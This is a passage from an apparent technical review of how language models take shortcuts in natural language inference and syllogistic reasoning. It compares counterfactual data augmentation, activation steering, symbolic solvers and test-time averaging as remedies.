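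Both models did better on the defying pairs after the entailment-graph training than after fine-tuning on either of two ordinary NLI datasets, RTE and MNLI, though for DeepSeek the difference was under half a point. Llama-3-8B lost 4.3 points on those pairs after fine-tuning on RTE and 2.8 after MNLI, and neither dataset improved its results on the fitting pairs. The DeepSeek model lost just over 3 points on the defying pairs in each case. The critics' explanation does not easily account for the MNLI losses, since MNLI has almost no frequency cue to learn from. Perhaps fine-tuning on almost any NLI data makes a model rely more on the habit it acquired in pretraining.

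### Does frequency stand in for generality?

Cheng, Wang and Steedman also explain why the cue might be partly legitimate. Entailment usually runs towards the more general word, which tends to be more common. In WordNet, they found that specific verbs had an average frequency of 4.13, while the general verbs directly above them averaged 12.18. On this view, a model that learns to prefer common hypotheses has learned a rough version of a true principle, which is why the training helps at all.

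The principle is too rough to support the whole defence. When the researchers looked for such word pairs in the true entailments of Levy/Holt, the hypothesis had the more general word in 92 cases and the more specific one in 65, so the principle held in 59% of cases. It did somewhat better on the non-entailments, where the hypothesis had the more specific word in 101 of 157 cases. The principle is unreliable partly because a single word is a poor guide to how general a whole predicate is.

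The defying pairs, where generality and frequency conflict, test the defence more directly. A model that had learned about generality would treat "acquired" as broader than "bought", even though it is the rarer word, and would have improved on these pairs. None of the four models improved by more than 1.6 points. What they learned seems to help mainly where generality and frequency coincide, as it would if they had learned only frequency.

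Developers could remove the cue by pairing each true rule that runs from a rare verb to a common one with a true rule that runs from a common verb to a rare one, and by balancing the negatives in the same way. The graph has enough rules to make this feasible. Cheng, Wang and Steedman did not run that experiment, but if a model trained on such a balanced set improved on both groups, the critics' case against this particular method would largely fail.

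### The record of label-flipping edits

Researchers had already found the same problem with label-flipping edits. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on different mixtures of original SNLI pairs and pairs that crowd workers had revised. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
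| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With equal amounts of data, the edits raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on the original pairs by 4 points. They also removed most of the clues in the hypotheses. A small network that saw only the hypothesis got 60% of the original pairs right after training on 8,300 of them, and 44% after training on the mixture. Always choosing the most common label would give 35%. Kaushik and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, from 69% to 44%, but the 69% comes from a training set sixty times the size of the mixture.

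The revised test pairs came from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, so a model could do well on them by learning how these workers edit. For sentiment analysis, where the task is to decide whether a review is positive, Kaushik and colleagues also tested on text from other sources. Compared with training on the same amount of unedited data, BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. They did not run this test for NLI.

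*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on three sets of SNLI data. The first had 1,700 original pairs, the second combined those pairs with workers' edits of them for a total of 8,300, and the third had 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MNLI, whose sentences come from ten kinds of text, the model trained on the mixture did better than the one trained on 1,700 pairs but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Adding edits therefore helps compared with adding nothing, but a developer could do as well by paying for new examples, provided that writing one takes about as long as editing one.

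The edits hurt performance on some tests. One set of test items adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces the word "not" without changing the meaning. The model trained on the mixture did worse on these items than both other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the mixture and 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. An edited example repeats most of the original, so it exposes a model to less new language than an entirely new example does.

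### Why training ignores useful cues that nobody edited

Nitish Joshi and He He explain these results with a simple model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns the entailment into a contradiction. A model trained on both versions can learn that the verb matters, but because "two" appears in both, it can also learn to ignore the number. It may then fail when another hypothesis mentions three children.

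To put this into numbers, let the label y be +1 for "entails" and −1 for "does not entail". Suppose each example has three features, for the verb, the number and the presence of a negation word. The verb and the number are useful everywhere. Negation is spurious, which means that it goes with the label in the training data but not in general. Each feature equals y plus random noise with a variance of 1. Linear regression then predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features x, and the best weights are

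w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

where Cov(x, x) records how the features vary together and Cov(x, y) how each varies with the label. With k informative features of equal strength, each gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + k). The three features therefore start with 1/4 each.

Now a worker edits every example by reversing the verb feature, which flips the label and leaves the number and the negation word alone. Each value of the number feature then appears equally often with "entails" and "does not entail", so it no longer predicts the label and its weight falls to zero. The weight of the negation feature also falls to zero, which is the purpose of the method. From these data, the regression cannot distinguish a useful feature that nobody edited from a spurious one. The table shows the weights for this and two other kinds of edit.

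| Training data | Verb (useful) | Number (useful) | Negation (spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| With edits to the verb | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits to the verb and the number | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| With edits to the verb and negation | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last row shows how an existing spurious cue can grow. If workers add "not" whenever they turn an entailment into a contradiction, negation changes together with the label in the edited data. Negation then takes over part of the weight that the number has lost, and its own weight rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

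The same algebra applies to content-swapped data. Let the three features be the meaning of the predicates, their frequency and the model's memory of the hypothesis, again with a weight of 1/4 each. Random names make memory uninformative, so its weight drops to zero and the other two rise to 1/3 each. The swap therefore strengthens the frequency shortcut as much as it strengthens the use of meaning. A real language model isn't a linear regression, and its cues are not equally strong, but the rough estimate for Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern, with the gain split almost evenly between understanding and frequency.

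Joshi and He also calculate when edits do more harm than good. They assume that the useful features together are as strong as the spurious ones, and that the spurious ones have no relation to the label at test time. Let a be the share of the useful signal that the edits cover. The error, measured against a classifier that uses all the useful features and no others, is 1/6 without edits. With them it is

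(1 − a) ÷ (2 × (1 + a))

which is larger than 1/6 whenever a is less than 1/2. The published threshold is 0.767, but the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited useful features, which exists because both go with the label. With that term restored, edits are worthwhile if they cover more than half of the useful signal. The condition is easier to meet than Joshi and He thought, though it may still be demanding for NLI, where a label can depend on verbs, numbers, word order, "all" and "some", and much else.

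Fan, Chen and colleagues (*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, 2023) reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation and call the problem "myopia". They predict that edits should help most on tasks with few useful features, such as sentiment analysis, and least on complex ones such as NLI. This matches the gains on reviews and tweets and the lack of gains on MNLI. To reduce the problem, they add two penalties during training. One discourages a classifier that suits only the original examples or only the edited ones. The other discourages differences between an example and its edited version in the part of the model's representation that doesn't affect the answer. On MNLI, the penalties raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.7% and BERT's from 63.5% to 64.7%, so they recover a little of what the edits lose.

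### Tests on real edits

Joshi and He tested their explanation by sorting the workers' edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words, or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained on insertions scored 79% on test pairs made by insertion, against 75% for the ordinary model, but 55% on test pairs made by changing a negation, against 69%. The negation test set has only 80 pairs, but a 14-point gap is too large to dismiss.

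With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers added more types of edit. In another experiment, they used 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits, and the damage mostly vanished. The model trained with insertions then scored 77% on the negation pairs, the same as the ordinary model. Mixing ordinary pairs into content-swapped data might likewise preserve useful cues, but it would also restore some of the reward for using memory.

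The edits did strengthen two known shortcuts in the data. Hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were more often contradictions in the edited set than in the original pairs. On MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data. On the items with the added phrase about false and true, it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, which confirms Huang and colleagues' result. Pairs with many words in common were also more often entailments in the edited set. The effect of that change on behaviour is unclear, because models trained on either set got fewer than 10% of the relevant HANS items right.

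The method also helped less with larger training sets and stronger models. Edited SNLI data beat ordinary data on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored 59.7% with ordinary data and 60.2% with edited data, whereas RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. A stronger model already learns many useful cues from ordinary examples, so it is hurt more if training teaches it to ignore them. Llama-3-70B's tiny gain from the entailment-graph data may have a similar cause.

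### Edits written by language models

Since 2022, researchers have replaced crowd workers with language models, which write more varied edits at lower cost. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, split each premise into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a different label would apply. A program then discarded edits that used negation words or copied too much of the hypothesis, the two cues that Joshi and He had seen grow. Finally, a separate NLI model checked each edit by computing

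Δ = p(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

and kept the edits that raised the probability of the new label by a large margin.

Human judges found that 83% of the resulting pairs had the intended label, the same as for the crowd workers' edits, and the wording was much more varied. Chen and colleagues then added the edits to 100,000 SNLI pairs and trained a larger version of RoBERTa. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.5% pooled over seven tests that target known shortcuts, and from 76.7% to 79.4% on data from other sources. On the stress test that includes the negation items, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 77.0%, whereas training with the crowd workers' edits had given 71.3%.

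Training set size doesn't explain the gain, because a model trained on 75,000 DISCO pairs alone beat the one trained on 100,000 ordinary pairs on all ten tests. The choice of examples might explain part of it, since Chen and colleagues edited the most ambiguous pairs in SNLI and cite earlier work suggesting that such pairs make models more robust even without edits. Still, DISCO is the best evidence that careless editing causes the growth of known shortcuts, and that developers can prevent it once they know which cues to filter out.

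Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, describe a newer generator called DICT. It works in three steps:

1. The classifier that will later receive the training data shows which phrases to edit. DICT takes the three phrases in the premise to which the classifier pays most attention.
2. A Qwen2.5 model rewrites these phrases. DPO then trains it to prefer rewrites that shift the classifier's prediction furthest towards the new label.
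3. The classifier trains on the original and the edited pairs together, with a lower weight on the edited ones.

The weight in the third step addresses the risk that a model will overfit to the edits. The loss is

loss = loss on original pairs + λ × loss on edited pairs

On a difficult subset of SNLI, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 58.29 without edits and 61.26 with the crowd workers' edits. With DICT's edits, it was 64.89 when λ was 0.6 but only 60.88 when λ was 1, which treats both kinds of pair equally. Gains on a larger SNLI sample and on MNLI were between 2 and 3 points. Zhang and colleagues report that 82% of DICT's edits produced the intended label, compared with 71% for the best earlier generator.

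That last figure is weaker evidence than DISCO's, because the classifier judged whether the label had changed. If the classifier already associates "not" with contradiction, a rewrite that only inserts "not" will count as a success, and DPO will teach the Qwen model to write more like it. The DICT paper describes no filter for negation or word overlap, and it tests on SNLI, MNLI and a sentiment dataset, none of which is built to expose a shortcut. Its results show that machine-written edits can raise ordinary accuracy, which Huang and colleagues had not found with crowd workers' edits, but they do not show whether the model relies less on shortcuts.

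*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a statistic to find phrases that predict a label by themselves, such as "is outdoors", which goes with entailment more than 80% of the time. A language model then edits the premise and keeps the hypothesis fixed, so that the same phrase occurs with different labels. Such a search would probably miss much of the frequency cue in the entailment-graph data, because that cue depends on how the verbs of the two statements compare in frequency, and many different verbs can produce it.

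## The case for fixing the problem in other ways

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's weights and can strengthen an unintended cue, such as verb frequency. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and correct the model while it is answering. They argue that many models already have the necessary logical ability but fail to apply it when the content is distracting. Qwen3-14B, for example, is almost unbiased on syllogisms when it writes out its reasoning. Users can switch these corrections off for questions that require stored knowledge, and some versions need neither labelled data nor access to the weights.

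### Written reasoning

The simplest correction is to ask the model to reason in steps before it answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried this in their 2025 study of validity and plausibility, using ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives results for four of them, with the content effect on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

| Model | Content effect, direct answer | Content effect, in steps | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, in steps |
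|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |

Accuracy rose for all ten models, and the content effect fell for nine. The exception, Qwen3-32B, had little bias to begin with. The benefit also depends on the model following the prompt. With two of the three wordings, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered directly instead of following the instruction.

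Reasoning in steps does not separate truth from validity inside the model, since the directions for "valid" and "true" overlapped about as much when the models reasoned as when they answered directly. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran a regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt. The content effect rose by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in overlap, and at the same overlap it was 0.19 higher when models answered directly than when they reasoned. Reasoning must therefore reduce the content effect mostly in some other way. One clue is that, after reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's internal states lay further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", so believability would probably change fewer verdicts.

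The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the overlap comes from pretraining text, in which most valid inferences start from true premises. If they are right, models lack examples of valid inferences from false premises, which content-swapped data and pseudo-words supply. Their explanation therefore supports fine-tuning as much as it supports written reasoning.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were more sceptical of reasoning in steps because they found that models often carry the bias into the steps. One model had to judge whether "no birds are cows" follows from "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds". It answered "valid" and explained that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but not in the premises.

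Maraia and colleagues' score multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between syllogisms where belief and logic agree and those where they conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point gap scores 90 × 0.8 = 72. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.7 when it reasoned in steps, close to the 89.66 × (1 − 0.147) = 76.5 that Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures give. For the newer Qwen3-14B, Maraia and colleagues report 83.1, but Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures give at least 95. Maraia and colleagues told the models to finish within a few sentences and cut them off after 512 tokens (word pieces), which may have lowered the score of a model trained to reason at length.

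Written reasoning has a weaker record on everyday entailment, where it removed much less of Llama-3-8B's attestation bias than fine-tuning did.

### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used the following procedure:

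1. Run the model on 2,400 syllogisms of known validity and record its activations at the end of each prompt, in the third quarter of its layers. A simple classifier could detect validity and plausibility most easily there.
2. Average the activations for the syllogisms that the model judged correctly, and separately for those it judged wrongly.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the steering vector Δφ.
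4. For each new input x, replace the activations φ(x) with φ(x) + αΔφ, where α sets the strength and direction of the push.

If the two averages were (2, 1) and (1, 3), the vector would be (1, −2). With α at 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) would become (1.5, 1).

The vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's content effect from 5.39 to 0.96 points and raised its accuracy from 88.85% to 89.90%. The much weaker Llama-3.2-1B improved from 58.17% to 73.56% accuracy, and its content effect fell from 44.04 to 6.35 points. Valentino and colleagues report each model at its best α, so these results are probably a little optimistic. Like the SemEval measure, theirs also counts a general leaning towards "valid" or "invalid", so some of the reduction may have nothing to do with belief.

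The fixed vector did not help two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid syllogisms and a positive α on invalid ones. The vector thus largely shifts the model towards one answer or the other, so a fixed setting can lose as much accuracy on one group as it gains on the other.

They therefore let the input determine the sign of α. Their method, K-CAST, finds the training syllogisms whose activations are most similar to those of the new input, takes a majority vote of their labels (valid or invalid), and steers the model towards the result. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04. But the vote already predicts validity, so to show that the language model contributes something, researchers would have to compare the steered model's accuracy with that of the vote alone.

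Steering can also damage other abilities. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ProntoQA, a set of deductive problems with several premises, fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, though Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B each gained 3 to 4 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a vector without using validity labels. They averaged a model's activations while it judged validity, subtracted the average while it judged truth, and added 1.5 times the difference. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy hardly changed (81.62% to 82.21%), so the vector mainly spread the errors more evenly. For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. They give the same 96.70% for step-by-step reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

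### Steering, reasoning and fine-tuning on the same task

Maraia and colleagues steer towards a more specific target. They pair each syllogism with an abstract twin, so that "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y". In each of five or six middle layers, a small network learns to predict the activations for the abstract version from those for the real one. At test time, the model processes the syllogism twice, once to make the prediction and once to mix it in:

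new activation = (1 − α) × original activation + α × predicted abstract activation

They compared this with step-by-step prompting and with fine-tuning on both the real and the abstract versions, using a variant of LoRA. The table gives each method's bias-penalised scores on English syllogisms. The first column averages three splits of the data, and the other columns use one split.

| Model | No remedy | Reasoning in steps | Steering | Fine-tuning |
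|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 94.8 | 88.1 |

Steering and fine-tuning perform similarly, and neither is always better. The same is true in other languages, although both methods used only English training examples. Averaged over French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, Gemma-2-9B scored 89.7 with steering and 93.4 with fine-tuning.

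The steering networks also learn from validity labels. Their training pulls each prediction towards an abstract syllogism with the same validity and pushes it away from one with the opposite validity. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B got about 96% of the real syllogisms right with steering, but only 83% of the abstract ones without it. Removing the distracting content should raise the model's accuracy only to its level on abstract syllogisms. The extra 13 points presumably come from what the networks learned about validity, so this kind of steering is partly supervised training that happens outside the model's weights.

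Developers can switch steering off, and they sometimes need to. On a multilingual set of exam questions, it lowered accuracy more in subjects such as geography, biology and history than in algebra and formal logic. Someone then has to decide which questions to apply steering to.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared step-by-step prompting, symbolic representations, steering and fine-tuning, using the SemEval training data, and their fine-tuned Phi-4 came out best.

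### Symbolic solvers

Some SemEval systems use the language model only to extract a syllogism's form, and a program then decides whether it is valid. Muhamad and colleagues have Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism with letters, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A program matches each sentence to one of the four standard forms, works out the mood and figure, and checks whether the combination is in the list of 24 valid forms. The system got every item in the first subtask right, including those that Gemini alone got wrong. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, combined text patterns and a language model to extract the mood and figure, used the same kind of check, and also scored 100.

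For the twelve-language subtask, Muhamad and colleagues told Gemini to translate only the logical words, such as "all" and "is", and to keep the nouns in the original language. This raised accuracy from 96.88% to 100%. Without this instruction, differences in how languages express "all" or "some" produced sentences the program could not read.

Translation is the weak point of these systems. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A syllogism is valid if its premises can be true together but the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot. Z3 applies this test without error, but it was right on only 74.7% of the 960 training syllogisms. It accepted only 52% of the valid ones, because a mistranslated premise almost always breaks a valid inference and rarely creates one.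 One translation turned "There are no humans that are not made of glass" into "No humans are made of glass".

Akinfaderin and Diallo used the Z3 solver only when five language-model classifiers split three to two. Z3's answer replaced the majority's in 30 cases and was correct in 19 of them, which helped raise accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

The choice of notation affects how many translation errors models make. Muhamad and colleagues got 98.95% accuracy with plain sentences like "All B are A" and 96.85% with first-order logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports that a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, translated better into LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use, than into a prover's own syntax. Models presumably make fewer mistakes in a notation they have seen often.

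Fine-tuning did about as well in the competition as Muhamad and colleagues' approach. Shaikh and colleagues' small classifiers also reached perfect scores on the first three subtasks. They scored 37.78 on the fourth and hardest subtask, where Muhamad and colleagues scored 37.88.

### Why solvers don't reach everyday entailment

A lookup works for syllogisms because "all", "some" and "no" determine whether the conclusion follows, but everyday entailment depends on what the verbs mean. A translator would turn "Google bought YouTube" into bought(Google, YouTube) and "Google owns YouTube" into owns(Google, YouTube). A solver would treat "bought" and "owns" as unrelated symbols and output that the second statement does not follow from the first.

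To get the right answer, the solver also needs the premise that whoever buys something owns it. Deciding whether this premise is true is the original NLI task. A developer could take such rules from an entailment graph, but then the graph's missing and mistaken rules would cause errors again. Asking a language model for the rules would bring back frequency bias and probably some attestation bias.

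### Asking about cases where memory is right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found a way to use attestation bias instead of removing it. Suppose the question is whether "lions are fed on hay" entails "lions eat hay". It does, but a model that answers from memory will say no. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the types of the arguments, here an animal and a food.
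2. Ask it for about ten facts with the same predicate and types, such as "horses are fed on oats".
3. Put the original question about each fact: if horses are fed on oats, do horses eat oats?
4. Average the model's confidence in "true" over all the answers.

When a premise is true and entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so memory and logic lead to the same answer. Without entailment, many of the new hypotheses should be false, and a model that relies on memory will reject them.

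The table gives Llama-3-70B's AUC on the one-way part of Levy/Holt, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. The last two columns separate pairs that fit the frequency cue from pairs that contradict it.

| | All pairs | Memory agrees with label | Memory disagrees with label | Frequency agrees with label | Frequency disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 36.66 | 81.08 | 0.01 | 33.30 | 47.87 |
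| Averaged over new facts | 50.89 | 69.59 | 23.83 | 51.97 | 42.27 |

The method reduces the gap caused by memory from 81 points to 46. It also makes the model depend more on verb frequency, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the popular names that the model picks for its facts. Fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data had a similar side effect, since nearly all its gains came from pairs that fit the frequency cue. Avoiding retraining therefore does not by itself prevent a second shortcut.

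The method also fails when a hypothesis is usually true when the premise is, but doesn't follow from it. To test whether "Google owns YouTube" entails "Google bought YouTube", the model might recall that Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Amazon owns Whole Foods. Both were bought by their owners, so the average would wrongly favour entailment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only make a statistical guess, so they ask for varied facts.

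### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a helper model edit the input and then average the main model's predictions. One of their tasks is to decide from a short biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal. The shortcut is gender. The helper writes one version of the biography about a man and one about a woman, and the main model classifies both. The final prediction is

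f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) × M(x edited to have shortcut value s)

where M is the model's probability for one label, here "paralegal", and the weights wₛ sum to 1. If the weights don't depend on the person's original gender, neither does the prediction.

Matton and colleagues prove that the best weights are

wₛ(x) = P(s | the relevant content of x)

which is how often the training data paired this kind of content with shortcut value s. Suppose that 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys in the training data were women, that the two jobs were equally common, and that a biography's content alone makes it 80% likely to describe a paralegal. A model trained on these data will give a probability of 0.987 for the female version and 0.174 for the male one. The content goes with women in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of cases, so the best average is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80, which is correct.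 Equal weights give 0.58.

The best weights depend on the training data, so in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data. Matton and colleagues show that a model's own probability for each edited text can supply the weights if the model has accurately learned the distribution of the training texts and the edited versions do not differ in fluency or length in ways that affect their probability.

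Equal weights are a safer choice. Under the researchers' assumptions, changing the gender moves the model's log-odds by the same amount for every biography, so an average with fixed weights still ranks the biographies in the best possible order, and only the probabilities are wrong (0.58 instead of 0.80, for example). Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses the model's own probabilities if three checks on unlabelled data raise no warning, and equal weights otherwise.

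The second task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems. The shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, and tested them on data in which the relation was reversed. The table gives the average AUC for models trained only to produce the label, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

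| | Grading mathematics | Attorney or paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on skewed data | 7.7 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuned on skewed data, with averaging | 67.6 | 94.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 11.3 | 76.2 |
| Not fine-tuned, with averaging | 60.9 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 79.1 | 94.5 |

For models that had learned the shortcut in fine-tuning, averaging matched balanced training on the biographies but scored 11.5 points lower on mathematics. The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings, and with averaging the models graded only 52% of the solutions correctly, against 72% after balanced training. When the models had also learned to predict the input text, averaging did slightly better than balanced training on mathematics (72.5 against 68.8), perhaps because the weights contain a hint about the label.

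Attestation bias comes from pretraining, so the rows for models without fine-tuning are the more relevant comparison. Balanced fine-tuning beat these models by 18 points on mathematics and 15 on biographies. Part of this lead must come from training on the task, with 3,500 solutions or 2,000 biographies.

Matton and colleagues' method needs a known shortcut with a short list of possible values, and they did not test it on entailment. Gender in their data has two values, whereas a hypothesis can contain any pair of names. A helper model could swap in several random pairs and average the answers, but the verbs would stay the same, so any frequency bias would remain.

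### What fine-tuning still offers

A fine-tuned model answers each question in one pass with no extra computation, whereas all these remedies except a fixed steering vector add work to every query. Written reasoning makes answers longer, Maraia and colleagues' steering processes each input twice, and averaging needs a helper to write each edited version and an extra prediction for each one. Liu and colleagues' method took about 109 GPU-hours to answer 1,784 questions with Llama-3-70B. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size in about 84 GPU-hours, and had to do so only once. The hardware may differ, but the difference would be large for a system that answers thousands of questions a day.

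Fine-tuning also doesn't require anyone to identify the logical form of each input. A lookup table needs a syllogism and a correct translation of it, and a user who asks whether a contract obliges a tenant to repaint the flat supplies neither. A fine-tuned model takes the sentences as written. Its developers still have to know which shortcut they want to remove, but only when they build the training set.

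## Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Cheng and colleagues tested their entailment-graph training only on NLI, leaving open whether the gains extend to other tasks. Few people need a model that answers "True" or "False" to if-then questions. The company with the HR rulebook benefits only if the model also relies more on the text it is given when answering ordinary questions.

The table lists possible changes of task from smallest to largest. The examples are for a model trained on pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London".

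| Change | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New words | The same rule about Ada Lovelace and Lima |
| New dataset of the same task | Pairs that crowd workers wrote about everyday scenes |
| Longer or unseen logical forms | A hypothesis that follows only from two premises together |
| Different task | "Where did Jobs die?", asked about an altered article |
| Open-ended use | An assistant that discusses a rulebook with staff |

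### New words and new datasets

Content-swapped training generalises well to new words. After training on pseudo-words, Llama-3-8B solved at least 94% of syllogisms with real nouns, and entailment-graph training raised its AUC by 12 points on test pairs with swapped common names.

Results on new datasets are weaker. The entailment-graph training hardly helped Llama-3-8B on SNLI, and adding label-flipping edits to SNLI improved results on MNLI no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

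The result is more encouraging for fallacy detection, where the task is to decide whether a text contains bad reasoning. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, started from a DeBERTa classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 news comments covering eight kinds of fallacy. The classifier often flagged sound reasoning, apparently because it treated words like "therefore" and "doctor" as signs of a fallacy.

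Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of texts that share most of their wording but have opposite labels. In one pair, a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours "is probably hungry" (valid) or "must be a terrible guitar player" (fallacy). Because these edits flip the label, the experiment tests the older method, not content swapping. The new test set had 300 texts, mostly from Reddit, and half were valid.

| | F1 on CoCoLoFa | Valid texts wrongly flagged | Fallacies missed |
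|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 86.2 | 96 of 150 (64.0%) | 24 of 150 (16.0%) |
| With the 703 pairs, each used three times | 86.6 | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 7 of 150 (4.7%) |

The pairs made almost no difference on CoCoLoFa but a large difference on Reddit. False positives and false negatives both fell, so the classifier didn't simply become more reluctant to flag texts.

However, the test set favours the method, because Singh chose the valid texts so that about 60% contained phrases like "experts say" or "therefore", which are the cues the pairs neutralise. The gain would probably be smaller on a random sample of Reddit posts. Singh also trained each version only once and did not train a version on the same amount of extra ordinary text for comparison. The SNLI edits lost their advantage in that comparison.

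A carefully worded prompt can also do better than the training. With such a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B without the training wrongly flagged 9.3% of the valid texts, compared with 54% when the prompt just asked whether the text contained a fallacy. The trained classifier needs no prompt, so its results do not depend on how a user phrases the request.

### Relations and rules missing from the training data

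After training on two-premise syllogisms, Llama-3-8B solved 85% of four-premise chains, but those chains used the same "all", "no" and "some" as the training data. Models do worse when researchers leave a whole type of inference out of the training data.

In *CLOMO*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) gave models a short passage of reasoning and two extra premises. The first premise is a necessary assumption of the passage, is a sufficient assumption, strengthens the passage or weakens it. The model has to edit the passage so that the second premise has that relation to it instead. In one example, the passage predicts that a country will soon import grain because its people are eating more meat, which takes a lot of grain to produce. The premise that importing meat is cheaper weakens this prediction. The model must rewrite the passage so that it is weakened instead by the premise that rich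 and poor people there eat about the same amount of meat. The model thus learns to write something like label-flipping edits itself.

GPT-4 scores each answer with the formula

score = c(p₁, a) × c(p₂, a′) − c(p₂, a) × c(p₂, a′)

where p₁ and p₂ are the premises, a is the original passage, a′ is the edited one, and c is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it does not. Since p₁ should always bear the relation to a, an answer scores 1 only if p₂ bears the relation to the edited passage and did not bear it to the original. Human experts scored 0.58 on average. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of experts only moderately, so small differences in score mean little.

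The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B on 600 examples, and then again with one relation left out. The table shows the model's scores on that relation when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Relation | Test items | Trained on all four relations | Trained without this relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary assumption | 79 | 0.494 | 0.434 |
| Sufficient assumption | 14 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
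| Strengthens | 35 | 0.771 | 0.457 |
| Weakens | 72 | 0.611 | 0.222 |

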